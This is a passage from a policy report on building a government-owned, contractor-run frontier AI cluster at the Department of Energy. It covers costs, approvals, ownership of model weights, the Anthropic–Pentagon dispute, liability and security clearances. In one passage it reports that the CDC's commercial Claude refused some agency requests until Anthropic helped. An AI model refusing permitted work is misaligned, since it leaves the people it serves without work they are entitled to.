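DOE runs most of its laboratories and plants through management-and-operating contracts, so its spending on those contracts is a fair measure of what the GOCO system costs. In fiscal year 2015, DOE spent almost $19 billion on 22 of them, nearly three-quarters of its total spending, according to *Department of Energy* (2016) by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

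The figure has grown considerably since. GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024) reports that DOE committed about $36.7 billion to management-and-operating contracts in fiscal year 2023, out of $46.3 billion for all contracts. This isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure, which counts money spent rather than money committed. But commitments were $17.1 billion in 2013, so they more than doubled in ten years, before adjusting for inflation.

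The largest AI companies spend far more than DOE pays its operators. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 capital spending plans of five of them at up to $828 billion in total: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft, up to $145 billion for Meta and up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. Some of this is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but at that rate the five companies spend as much in about 16 days as DOE does on management-and-operating contracts in a year. Amazon alone spent $78.7 billion between July and September (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), more than twice what DOE committed to its operators in all of 2023.

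This spending is straining the companies. In the third quarter, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in, yet they plan to spend more in 2027. A federal buyer would have to compete with them for chips, and Alphabet alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders first, but that would delay a company's orders.

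The federal government as a whole could afford a cluster. It spends roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, and a $44 billion cluster would cost less than 5 percent of that. DOE could not pay for it from its current budget without giving up a large part of its other work, so Congress would have to keep appropriating new money for it.

### What it would cost to replace the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a data center costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power its servers can draw. About $30 billion buys computing hardware, and $14 billion buys everything else, including land, buildings, power equipment and cooling. By a rough calculation at that price, the $10 billion cluster in the earlier training-run example would have a little under a quarter of a gigawatt.

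The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The cluster has one gigawatt of server power and costs what a commercial one cost in late 2025, with nothing added for higher security.
- New hardware costs as much as the old did, and fits into the same building with the same power and cooling.
- The owner replaces an equal share of the hardware every year and gets nothing for the old equipment.
- DOE's management-and-operating contracts still cost $36.7 billion a year, as they did in 2023.

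The remaining assumption is how long the hardware lasts. Alphabet told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five in 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Dividing $30 billion by six gives a replacement cost of $5 billion a year.

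| Life of the hardware | Yearly replacement cost | Share of DOE's management-and-operating contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $10.0 billion | 27 percent |
| 5 years | $6.0 billion | 16 percent |
| 6 years | $5.0 billion | 14 percent |
| 7 years | $4.3 billion | 12 percent |

Even the six-year figure is nearly four times the average yearly value of the whole Oak Ridge contract. The government would also be spending as much every year as its entire commitment to the Genesis Mission announced in July.

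The shorter lives may be closer to the truth. Fortune (2026) reports one analyst's argument that AI chips become obsolete much sooner than the companies assume in their accounts, because a chip's economic life ends when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and financing. A government cluster wouldn't have to earn revenue, so DOE could use old chips for less demanding jobs, such as running finished models for federal agencies. It would still need new chips for frontier training, because a developer using old hardware falls behind its rivals.

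Replacing hardware is only part of the yearly cost. Epoch AI's fuller model of a one-gigawatt site adds electricity, maintenance, staff, taxes and the cost of capital. The total is about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity is only about $600 million of this under the model's assumptions about price and use. The government borrows more cheaply than a company and would avoid some of the taxes, but it would also have to pay for guards, shielded rooms and security clearances.

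To keep up, a federal cluster would have to expand as well as replace its hardware. The computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, a federal cluster that matched the record on its opening day and stayed at the same capacity would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later, and about 3 percent after three years. Newer chips would let it do more work with the same power, but the private sites would be buying them too. A developer doesn't need the world's largest cluster for every sensitive project, but it would want something close to it for its best model, which is the one most worth protecting.

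### How DOE approves a large project

DOE manages construction and major equipment projects of $50 million or more under a standing order, 413.3B. A project has to pass five approvals, which the department calls critical decisions:

- Officials agree that there is a need.
- They choose an approach and a rough range of costs.
- They fix the baseline, meaning the cost, the completion date and what the finished project must be able to do.
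- They allow construction to start.
- They accept the finished project and allow it to start operating.

More expensive projects need approval from more senior officials. If a project goes too far beyond its baseline, DOE must decide whether to cancel the project or set a new baseline. The office in charge has to investigate what went wrong, and for projects of $100 million or more, a separate DOE office arranges an independent review.

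These steps make sense for a plant that will handle uranium for fifty years, but they fit a cluster less well because the chips officials choose when they set the baseline could be a generation old by the time the building is ready. Changing the chips midway is also risky. In its 2024 report, GAO found that changed requirements contributed to most of the canceled solicitations and terminated contracts it examined at DOE.

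The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 is the department's best-known recent case of a project going wrong. According to GAO's *Modernizing the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025), NNSA began planning it in 2004, with a first cost estimate of $1.1 billion.

| Date of estimate | Cost | Full operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1.4 billion to $3.5 billion | |
| 2010 | $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion | |
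| March 2018 | $6.5 billion | 2026 |
| December 2024 | $10.35 billion | 2034 |

The price rose even though NNSA had cut much of the original plan in 2012 and left that work in older buildings. NNSA investigated and blamed the contractor's poor performance, late warning of the overruns and a shortage of workers. Meanwhile, Y-12 has to keep processing uranium in a building from 1945, and its operator expects to spend about $463 million to do so safely until 2035.

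A data center is much simpler than a uranium plant and doesn't have to be certified against an accidental chain reaction. But other NNSA projects have had trouble too. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) reports that 16 major projects with approved baselines were a combined $4.8 billion over cost and 30 years behind schedule. The two main buildings of the uranium facility accounted for about 80 percent of the extra cost, but seven of the other projects had also exceeded their original budgets by more than 20 percent or were expected to. One frequent cause was poor project management by the operators, who oversee construction at their sites. A frontier developer that became an operator might have to oversee construction too.

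GAO has listed DOE's contract management as at high risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement since 1990 because the department has a record of supervising its contractors badly. In 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science, which owns Oak Ridge and Argonne, from the listing because it had made progress. In 2013 GAO limited the listing to contracts and projects of at least $750 million at NNSA and the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. The choice of owner within DOE would matter, because the Office of Science has a better record of completing projects but NNSA knows more about protecting secrets.

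To speed up projects, Energy Secretary Wright ordered in March 2025 that more junior officials or the laboratories themselves be allowed to approve those of up to $300 million, and that those between $300 million and $1 billion face fewer independent reviews. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) found that the formal rewrite of the order was on hold a year later, though the Office of Science had already given its laboratory directors the authority to approve 20 projects. GAO warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer.

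A $44 billion cluster is far above either limit, so it would gain nothing, but RAND's secure inference facility might benefit. The proof of concept would fall at or below the threshold where the order begins to apply, and the larger version is close to the limit for local approval.

DOE officials told GAO that they can add work to an existing management-and-operating contract quickly, sometimes within weeks. A laboratory's current operator could therefore start preparing a site without a new competition, though it would still need funding and project approvals.

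### How fast do private companies build?

In November 2025, Epoch AI reported times of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, so this threshold is easier to reach than a gigawatt of server power. Some of those times were forecasts, and a few can now be checked a year later.

Epoch AI had expected five sites to pass one gigawatt by July 2026. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the server power of the three largest, as of November, at about 1,037 megawatts for Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, 946 for xAI's Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's site in Abilene. With overheads added, all three have probably passed one gigawatt. The other two, which belong to Microsoft and Meta, rank lower and may not have. These estimates come mostly from satellite images and permits,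 and Epoch AI says about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. So private builders also miss dates, but by months.

Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grew in proportion to the data center's power capacity, a one-gigawatt cluster would lose about $5 billion, as much as a year's replacement chips would cost.

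GOCO projects can move quickly. DuPont had the first Hanford reactor running about eighteen months after construction began, though it had wartime powers and no fixed budget. DOE is also much better at buying supercomputers than at building nuclear plants. Lux took thirteen months. Oak Ridge's Frontier, a machine of about $600 million that the department announced in 2019 for delivery in 2021, became the world's fastest supercomputer in May 2022.

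Argonne's Aurora supercomputer was badly delayed. DOE announced it in 2015 for 2018, but Intel canceled the processor it depended on, and the redesigned machine opened to researchers only in January 2025. The delay came mostly from the supplier's unproven chip, not from DOE's approvals. DOE does best when it buys hardware close to what the maker already sells and installs it in a building that already has power. A frontier AI cluster could use standard chips, but it couldn't use an existing building, because a one-gigawatt cluster would need about forty times the roughly 25 megawatts that Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer draws.

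### Lockwood's objections, two years later

Glenn Lockwood, who moved from government supercomputing to the AI infrastructure business, thought in 2024 that the government should not try to train frontier models in parallel with the companies. He was replying to the Vanderbilt proposal for publicly owned and operated AI. He argued that, staffing problems aside, duplicating the companies' data centers would be "really expensive, even by government standards." He also doubted that the laboratories' machines were reliable enough, and said he would love to see one of them train a trillion-parameter model to completion, not just run the few steps needed for a paper.

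Lockwood asked what happens when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such lapse, the government contractor he worked for kept paying him. This favors contractor operation, but an operator with almost no capital of its own could not cover a frontier cluster's costs for long. By Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year, a one-gigawatt site costs about $23 million a day. A cluster left idle throughout the 43-day federal shutdown of late 2025 would have wasted about $1 billion. Congress could avoid this by appropriating several years' money at once.

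Lockwood's argument about cost has become stronger. According to Epoch AI, the leading data centers in mid-2024 had computing power equal to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and it expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million in 2026. A government that matched the leading clusters in 2024 would need one fourteen times as large to match Colossus 2.

He was less convincing on security. He wrote that the sites where companies trained frontier models were at least as well protected as classified data centers. RAND disagreed that year, and the Financial Times report of December 2026 also suggests otherwise.

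Lockwood accepted a public role. He cited DOE's way of buying supercomputers, in which contractors run the laboratories and computer companies build the machines, as a decades-long success that the Vanderbilt paper had left out. The federal government has since moved toward this model, with more private money than he described.

### Financing plants and leasing them out

The government has paid before for factories that private companies ran. In August 1940 a federal lending agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, set up the Defense Plant Corporation to build war plants and lease them to companies. It put several billion dollars into more than 2,000 projects, including most of the country's new capacity for aircraft engines, aluminum and synthetic rubber. The company leasing a plant usually planned it, supervised its construction and ran it, while the Defense Plant Corporation kept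 the title. Rent could be as low as a dollar a year if all the output went to the armed forces, and many leases gave the company an option to buy the plant afterward.

This arrangement was looser than the one at a GOCO ammunition plant. The company ran the factory as part of its own business and sold what it made, whereas the operator of an ammunition plant worked for a fee. The arrangement suited firms that had the skill to expand but feared being left with empty factories when the war ended.

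AI companies could develop the same fear if demand falls, and several are already short of cash. A modern version would let the government finance a cluster, write its security rules into the lease and get much of its money back as rent, but the government could lose money on resale. The corporation built a steelworks at Geneva, Utah, for about $200 million. After the war, the government sold it to U.S. Steel, which had run it, for less than $50 million, even though the plant had decades of working life left. If a developer left a one-gigawatt cluster after four years, the government would hold hardware with two years of its six-year life left, worth $10 billion on paper but possibly much less to any buyer.

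Leasing the chips from their maker or a cloud company, as Oak Ridge does with Lux, puts that risk on the owner. It doesn't make the chips cheaper, because the owner would charge for the risk and for its financing costs. Federal budget rules also reduce the benefit, since an agency generally has to set aside the money for a long lease at the start unless it can cancel cheaply. A short lease would avoid this and let DOE move to newer chips sooner, but at a higher price per year. It would be most useful for a pilot or an emergency, when speed matters more than cost.

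### Owning only the site

The cheapest option for the government is to have the companies own the chips. Buildings, power equipment and the rest of the facility account for $14 billion of Epoch AI's $44 billion. Spread over 20 years, which is within the seven-to-40-year range Alphabet uses for the useful lives of its data centers, that is $700 million a year, or about 2 percent of what DOE commits to its operators. The department could fund that far more easily than $5 billion to $10 billion for chips, and a developer that owned its hardware could replace it without asking Congress.

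DOE is already trying an even cheaper version. On July 29, 2026, it announced a privately funded campus, costing more than $100 billion, at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data centers. The power company NextEra will build and own the energy supply, including two gigawatts of gas-fired generation. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes similar plans for DOE land at Portsmouth, Ohio, and at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

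The private investment at Paducah is nearly three times DOE's yearly total for management-and-operating contracts, but only part of it is for computing. Tamborrino (2026), in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, reports 1.8 gigawatts of utility capacity but only about 1.2 gigawatts of computing, which would cost about $53 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Much of the rest presumably goes to power plants and batteries.

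Using federal land hasn't made the project quick. DOE took eight months to choose partners after issuing its request for offers. It expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino reports 2032. Kentucky's regulators still have to approve the power agreement. DOE also expects cleanup of the wider site to take until 2065 and cost about $17 billion.

Paducah shows that investors will put large sums into data centers on DOE land. But the announcement includes no AI developer as a tenant and no standard for protecting models, so as things stand the campus would be an ordinary private data center on federal land. To secure it, DOE would have to add federal guards, construction rules and control of the outside connections. Shielded rooms and separate power equipment are much cheaper to include in a design than to add to a finished building, so DOE would need to settle those terms with Brookfield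 before construction gets far.

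## Who would own the models, and could they still be sold to the public?

At Paducah, DOE would own only the land, so a developer renting space there would own its models as usual. But on a full GOCO cluster, DOE's contracts would normally give the government most of what the operator produces. This causes little trouble at a weapons plant, which has only one customer, but a frontier model has many millions of customers, whose payments help fund the next model. Before training anything valuable on a government machine, a developer would want a firm right to the weights and permission to sell them commercially.

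### Title to the weights

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissionable material, but no law gives it ownership of model weights. Ownership of weights from a GOCO cluster would therefore depend on the contract. The government could take a developer's weights for public use if it paid fair compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution's protection of property can cover trade secrets.

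DOE's standard data clause doesn't mention weights, but weights trained with public money would probably count as technical data or software, which the government owns. The government would also get "unlimited rights," which include the right to publish the material or give it to another company. No developer could accept that for a model that is valuable only if nobody else has a copy. Permission to claim copyright might not help, because American copyright requires human authorship and a training program adjusts the weights automatically.

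Inventions follow separate rules. The leading developers are too large to benefit from the Bayh-Dole Act, and DOE's statutes give the government title to a large company's inventions unless the department waives it. Even after a waiver, the government normally keeps a free and permanent license to use the invention for its own purposes.

| Item | Usual position under a DOE contract | What a developer would want |
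|---|---|---|
| Code and weights brought to the site | Private, if the company paid to develop them and marked them properly | An agreed list of files before work starts |
| Weights trained at the site | Probably the government's | Title, with limits on government use |
| Patentable training methods | The government's, unless DOE grants a waiver | A waiver in advance |
| Unpatented training methods | Open to unlimited government use if the operator records them as data | A promise of secrecy |

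The list of files would matter because developers often continue training an existing model. If a company brought in a model that had cost it $1 billion and trained it further at public expense, the new weights would combine both investments, and nobody could separate them afterward. The company and the government would have to agree on ownership before that training began.

DOE already has one arrangement that avoids most of this. Outside scientists can apply to use its particle accelerators and supercomputers, usually free of charge if they publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost of its time and can generally keep its data and inventions. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate, a 100-day run on a whole one-gigawatt cluster would cost about $2.3 billion. A developer that paid that much would have a strong claim to the weights. If the public paid,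 taxpayers could reasonably expect a share of the revenue or free use of the model.

A developer's departure would be harder to arrange. When DOE changes the operator of a laboratory, the new company takes over the equipment, the records and most of the work in progress. A developer would not let a rival inherit its weights, so it would insist on removing or destroying them first. The government could still replace a failing operator, but the new one would get the chips without the model.

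### The limit on competing with private companies

Oak Ridge and DOE's other contractor-run laboratories are federally funded research and development centers. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a center gets unusual access to government staff and property, and to confidential data from the government and its suppliers. In return, it must act in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. The regulation also states that the government doesn't intend a center to use this access to compete with private companies. A center may work for others only when the private sector doesn't offer the same work.

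The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), part of the rewrite that President Trump ordered, replaces that statement of intent with a prohibition, using the words "must not." It also bars a center from quantity production or manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it, and from bidding against other organizations for most federal contracts.

The bidding ban doesn't apply to the center's parent organization, so a developer that set up a subsidiary to run a government cluster could still offer the Pentagon models it had trained in its own data centers. But the exemption covers only bidding and doesn't allow the parent to sell a model that the subsidiary trained on government chips. A rival that had paid for its own cluster would have good grounds to complain about such a sale. It is less clear whether answering customers' questions would count as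 quantity production, since the phrase fits a factory better than a computer service.

Laboratories license their inventions to companies, which then sell products. DOE's standard terms call for operators to advertise technology available for licensing, so that other firms have a fair chance to license it. A frontier developer would want a guarantee that nobody else could license its model.

A GOCO site doesn't have to be a research center of this kind. Y-12 and Pantex are not, so DOE could run a cluster as a production plant and avoid the rule. To use a management-and-operating contract, it would still have to show that the work was largely separate from the operator's other business. Congress could remove both obstacles by passing a law for the cluster.

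### Commercial ammunition from Lake City

The Army owns the Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri and has allowed commercial production there for years. Winchester, the ammunition division of the chemical company Olin, operates the plant and also sells cartridges to the public. According to Olin's *Winchester Awarded U.S. Army Contract to Manage and Operate Lake City* (2019), Winchester took full control in October 2020 under a contract with an initial term of seven years, which the Army could extend by up to three years. *Olin Winchester wins contract to run Lake City Army ammo plant* (2019) notes that the company had already run the plant from 1985 to 2000.

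In 1992 Congress encouraged the operators of Army ammunition plants to use idle capacity for commercial work. Winchester, which runs one of these plants, must fill government orders first but may sell other ammunition it makes there to civilians. Federal rules normally require a contractor to pay rent for using government equipment on private work, though the Army can accept other benefits instead, such as upkeep of the plant.

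The Army defends the arrangement by arguing that its own demand rises and falls with wars. Civilian orders keep machines running and trained workers employed between wars, and spread fixed costs over more cartridges. The government still pays for some new capacity. The U.S. Army's *Army awards Next Generation Squad Weapon ammunition facility construction contract* (2024) announced that Winchester would build a new facility at Lake City to make ammunition for the Army's next rifle and machine gun.

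The sales have also drawn the Army into the debate over gun control. In 2023 The New York Times reported that Lake City had supplied billions of rounds to the civilian market and that gunmen had used some of them in mass shootings. Democratic state attorneys general then asked the White House to investigate the sales, and Republican attorneys general defended them. Because the government owned the plant, critics could hold the government responsible for selling cartridges that a private factory could also have sold. DOE would face similar criticism whenever someone misused a commercial model from its cluster.

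The government can let an operator sell to the public from its property, as it does at Lake City. The economic case is weaker for AI, because the Army uses civilian sales to keep a military plant ready, while AI developers already have plenty of commercial demand and their own clusters to meet it. The security problem is also different. Selling cartridges doesn't make the plant easier to rob or give buyers the means to produce more, but a developer that puts its weights in a commercial data center creates a second place where a thief can steal the whole product.

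### Reaching customers from a closed site

The developer could avoid that second copy by keeping the weights inside the government site and sending customers only the model's answers. RAND's secure inference facility would work this way for a small number of vetted users, but a public service would need a far larger connection to outside networks.

Selling to the public would remove most of the protection provided by limiting network speed, one of the strongest defenses against copying weights. Suppose each customer receives roughly 10,000 tokens of text a day, or about 40 kilobytes. A connection limited to one megabyte per second could carry 86 gigabytes a day, enough for about two million customers. A service with 100 million customers would send out four terabytes a day, twice the size of the two-terabyte model in RAND's example. An intruder who could hide stolen data in 1 percent of that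 traffic could copy the whole model in 50 days. Images and video would add even more traffic in which to hide data.

Serving customers from the site would also take a great many chips, which would then be unavailable for training. Customers might object to sending their questions through machines that the US government owns. A foreign company or a defense lawyer could reasonably prefer a service that ran elsewhere.

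Copying the finished weights to commercial data centers is therefore more practical for a popular model, but it gives up the site's protection for that model on the day of release. The site would still protect the weights until then, as well as the training code, the research behind the model and any unreleased versions. If Schneier and Sanders are right that models lose their value within months, even a short delay would make a theft less rewarding.

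A developer could preserve more of the protection by always keeping its best model at the site and releasing a smaller model trained to imitate it. A thief who broke into a commercial data center would then get the weaker model. But the developer could sell its best model only to the few customers the site could serve, so it would probably accept this arrangement only if the model were too dangerous to release or the government paid for the lost sales.

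### Sharing the site among rivals

The government would also have to decide which developers could use the site. Several companies are close to the frontier, and each has secrets that the others would like to see.

| Arrangement | Conflict of interest | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One developer operates a cluster for all of them | It could see its rivals' models or give them worse service | Rivals may refuse to come |
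| Each developer operates its own | Officials decide which companies get public chips | The government pays for several clusters |
| A neutral company operates it and developers are tenants | The operator could favor whichever work DOE rewards | The operator may lack frontier expertise |

Having one developer operate the cluster for everyone is the hardest arrangement to defend. The operator would schedule its competitors' training runs, repair their machines and investigate their security alerts. It would learn how much computing each rival was using, which is valuable even without access to the weights. The federal rule against conflicts of interest at research centers is meant to prevent this.

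Separate clusters would keep the companies apart. The government has funded rivals before, founding Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos competition in weapon design. The University of California operated both laboratories for more than fifty years, but unlike the AI companies, it had no commercial stake in what they designed. By the earlier estimates, three one-gigawatt clusters would cost $132 billion to build. Replacing their chips over six years would cost $15 billion a year, about 41 percent of what DOE committed to all its operating contracts in 2023. Officials would also have to choose the three companies, and a fourth developer paying for its own cluster could argue that Washington was subsidizing its competitors.

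A neutral operator such as Battelle could manage the building, power, cooling and guards, while each tenant kept its own staff and a separate part of the machine. Idaho National Laboratory's safeguards for competing reactor companies would be a starting point, but an AI site would also need physical separation, since tenants that shared a network or storage system could attack each other through it. The operator would also need a published rule for allocating chips when two developers wanted them in the same month.

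The neutral operator has the fewest conflicts of interest because it sells no models. Much of its disadvantage disappears if the developers do the training themselves, though the operator would then be more like a landlord than like UT-Battelle. None of the arrangements protects a developer from the government, which could favor one company or exclude another.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a developer and a government customer can fall out badly over how a model may be used, even when no one questions who owns it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, had granted the company a Top Secret facility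 clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see what the military asked the model.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that no supplier would have a veto over his department.

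On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3.

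Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on almost every claim. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had misused a procurement law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

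The second case depended on a broader law from 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog article, explains the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person," and the majority held that motive didn't matter, though it accepted that Anthropic meant well. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought the military could not be expected to keep using an old one forever.

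Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, and argued that Congress had not meant the law for a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the California decision. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic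 PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case and cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch. For now the exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

### What the dispute would mean at a government cluster

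If the government owned the weights, it could use them for any lawful purpose without asking the developer. A permanent license for government purposes would have nearly the same effect, even if the developer still owned the weights. A developer that wanted limits on use like Anthropic's would have to write them into the contract before training began.

Even a model the government owned could refuse government requests, because training also determines what a model will refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and the agency needed Anthropic's help to fix the problem. A government that owned a model would still depend on the developer's staff, or on other people with the same skills, to change the model's behavior. At a GOCO cluster, federal officials could at least watch the training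 and test each version as it was developed.

The developer would have more to lose at a GOCO cluster than Anthropic had as a supplier. After the president's order, NNSA issued stop-work orders to Anthropic, and other agencies removed its models from their systems, but Anthropic kept its weights, computers and commercial customers. If it had been training its next model on an NNSA-owned cluster, the same order could have stopped the training run and cut off the company's access to the weights stored there.

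A developer would want the right to leave with its weights within a fixed time, and an independent body to settle disputes while training continued. The government would resist both, since it might need to stop a dangerous run or keep a model from leaving. A workable contract would have to separate security orders, which the developer must obey at once, from disputes over permitted uses, which would not let officials seize the model. Someone would have to decide whether a given order was about security, and in the Anthropic case the Pentagon described a dispute over contract terms as a security risk.

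### Who would pay for harm?

If a criminal used a model trained at a GOCO cluster to shut down a hospital's computers, who paid for the damage would depend largely on how the criminal got the model, because Congress has passed no AI equivalent of the nuclear indemnity.

If the criminal had an ordinary customer account, the hospital would probably sue the developer that sold access. The developer might reply that DOE had authorized the training run and approved the transfer of the weights, but this would be a weak defense. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a military contractor from claims over a defective design, but only where the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor had warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A developer designs its own commercial model, and DOE's approval of the transfer would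 be a decision about security, not the model's design. The defense would be stronger for a model that an agency had specified in detail for its own work.

If the criminal used stolen weights, the hospital might blame whoever failed to protect the site. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes the acts of independent contractors and decisions that involve policy judgment. The first exclusion would cover a contractor's guard who missed an intruder, and the second might cover a DOE decision to spend less on cameras. The hospital could still sue the operator, but it might win and collect very little. Operators are often special-purpose companies with almost no capital, and UT-Battelle's parents have guaranteed its performance only to DOE, not to the public.

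An indemnity under Public Law 85-804, the 1958 law on unusually hazardous defense work, could reasonably cover harm from a government agency's own use of the model, and theft made possible by weak federal security. Covering commercial sales is harder to justify, because the developer would keep its profit and patents while the public paid for the damage. DuPont received unlimited protection in the 1940s after giving up its own profit and patents. Insurance could cover some of the commercial risk, though a developer would struggle to buy enough for a disaster. Congress could require a minimum amount of insurance and set a level above which the government would pay, as it did for nuclear power plants in 1957.

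## Would AI researchers work there, and would they stay if the operator changed?

A contract for a GOCO cluster could settle who owned the weights and who was liable for harm, but it couldn't guarantee that anyone would work there. The people a frontier developer most needs already earn high pay in ordinary offices and can move to a rival within weeks. At a government cluster, they would have to accept federal vetting, windowless rooms without phones, and limits on whom they could discuss their work with.

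A few AI staff, including OpenAI researchers with security clearances, have accepted such conditions, but clearing the whole team that trains a frontier model would be a much larger step.

### How long a clearance takes

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates clearance applicants for most of the government, including the staff of DOE's contractors. Its latest averages for defense contractors' employees are 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people with clearances. The Top Secret average includes 20 days to open the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

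Some official clearance times look shorter because they leave out the slowest cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that Top Secret investigations take 60 days, down from 157. That figure covers only the fastest 90 percent of cases and excludes the time officials then take to decide whether to grant the clearance. DOE makes its own clearance decisions for its contractors' staff. ClearanceJobs reported that in fiscal year 2024, DOE's fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took 144 to 174 days from start to finish. All these numbers should be treated with some caution, since GAO found that 86 percent of the clearance timing data it analyzed was inaccurate.

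The investigating agency hopes AI will speed up background checks. In June its officials said AI was cutting them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). One official described software that makes many tiny decisions and passes them to a human. This could shorten the investigation, but more than half of the 243 days comes afterward, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance.

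A frontier developer would also add noticeably to DOE's clearance workload. Minutes and slides from NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security, show 2,741 Top Secret clearance decisions for DOE contractor staff in the last quarter of 2025. A developer that brought 1,000 people would add more than a third to the number of decisions in a quarter like that. Accrediting secure facilities could take even longer than clearing staff. Contractors on the committee complained that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single office.

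People don't always have to wait for the final vetting decision before starting work. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers whom the government vets start after a preliminary check, though only about half of agencies supplied data. They can't see anything classified in the meantime, but if the model weights were unclassified, DOE could let new researchers start on the less sensitive parts of the work.

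An official told NISPPAC, a federal advisory committee on industrial security, that 98 percent of security clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably. That rate leaves out people who never apply, and LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks drug rules discourage many in Silicon Valley from applying. In its report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, specialists said that some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use while others overlook use from several years ago. Most states now allow some use of marijuana, but federal law still prohibits it.

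### Researchers born abroad

The citizenship requirement would exclude more researchers than the rules on drug use. LawAI notes that people who aren't US citizens cannot hold a clearance, though agencies can sometimes give them limited access to particular information.

Several studies suggest how much American AI depends on people from other countries:

- CSET's *Voices of Innovation* found that 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The study is several years old, and about three-quarters of the people it covered worked at universities.
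- Graduates of Chinese universities made up 38 percent of top AI researchers at American organizations in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute study that KrASIA cites.
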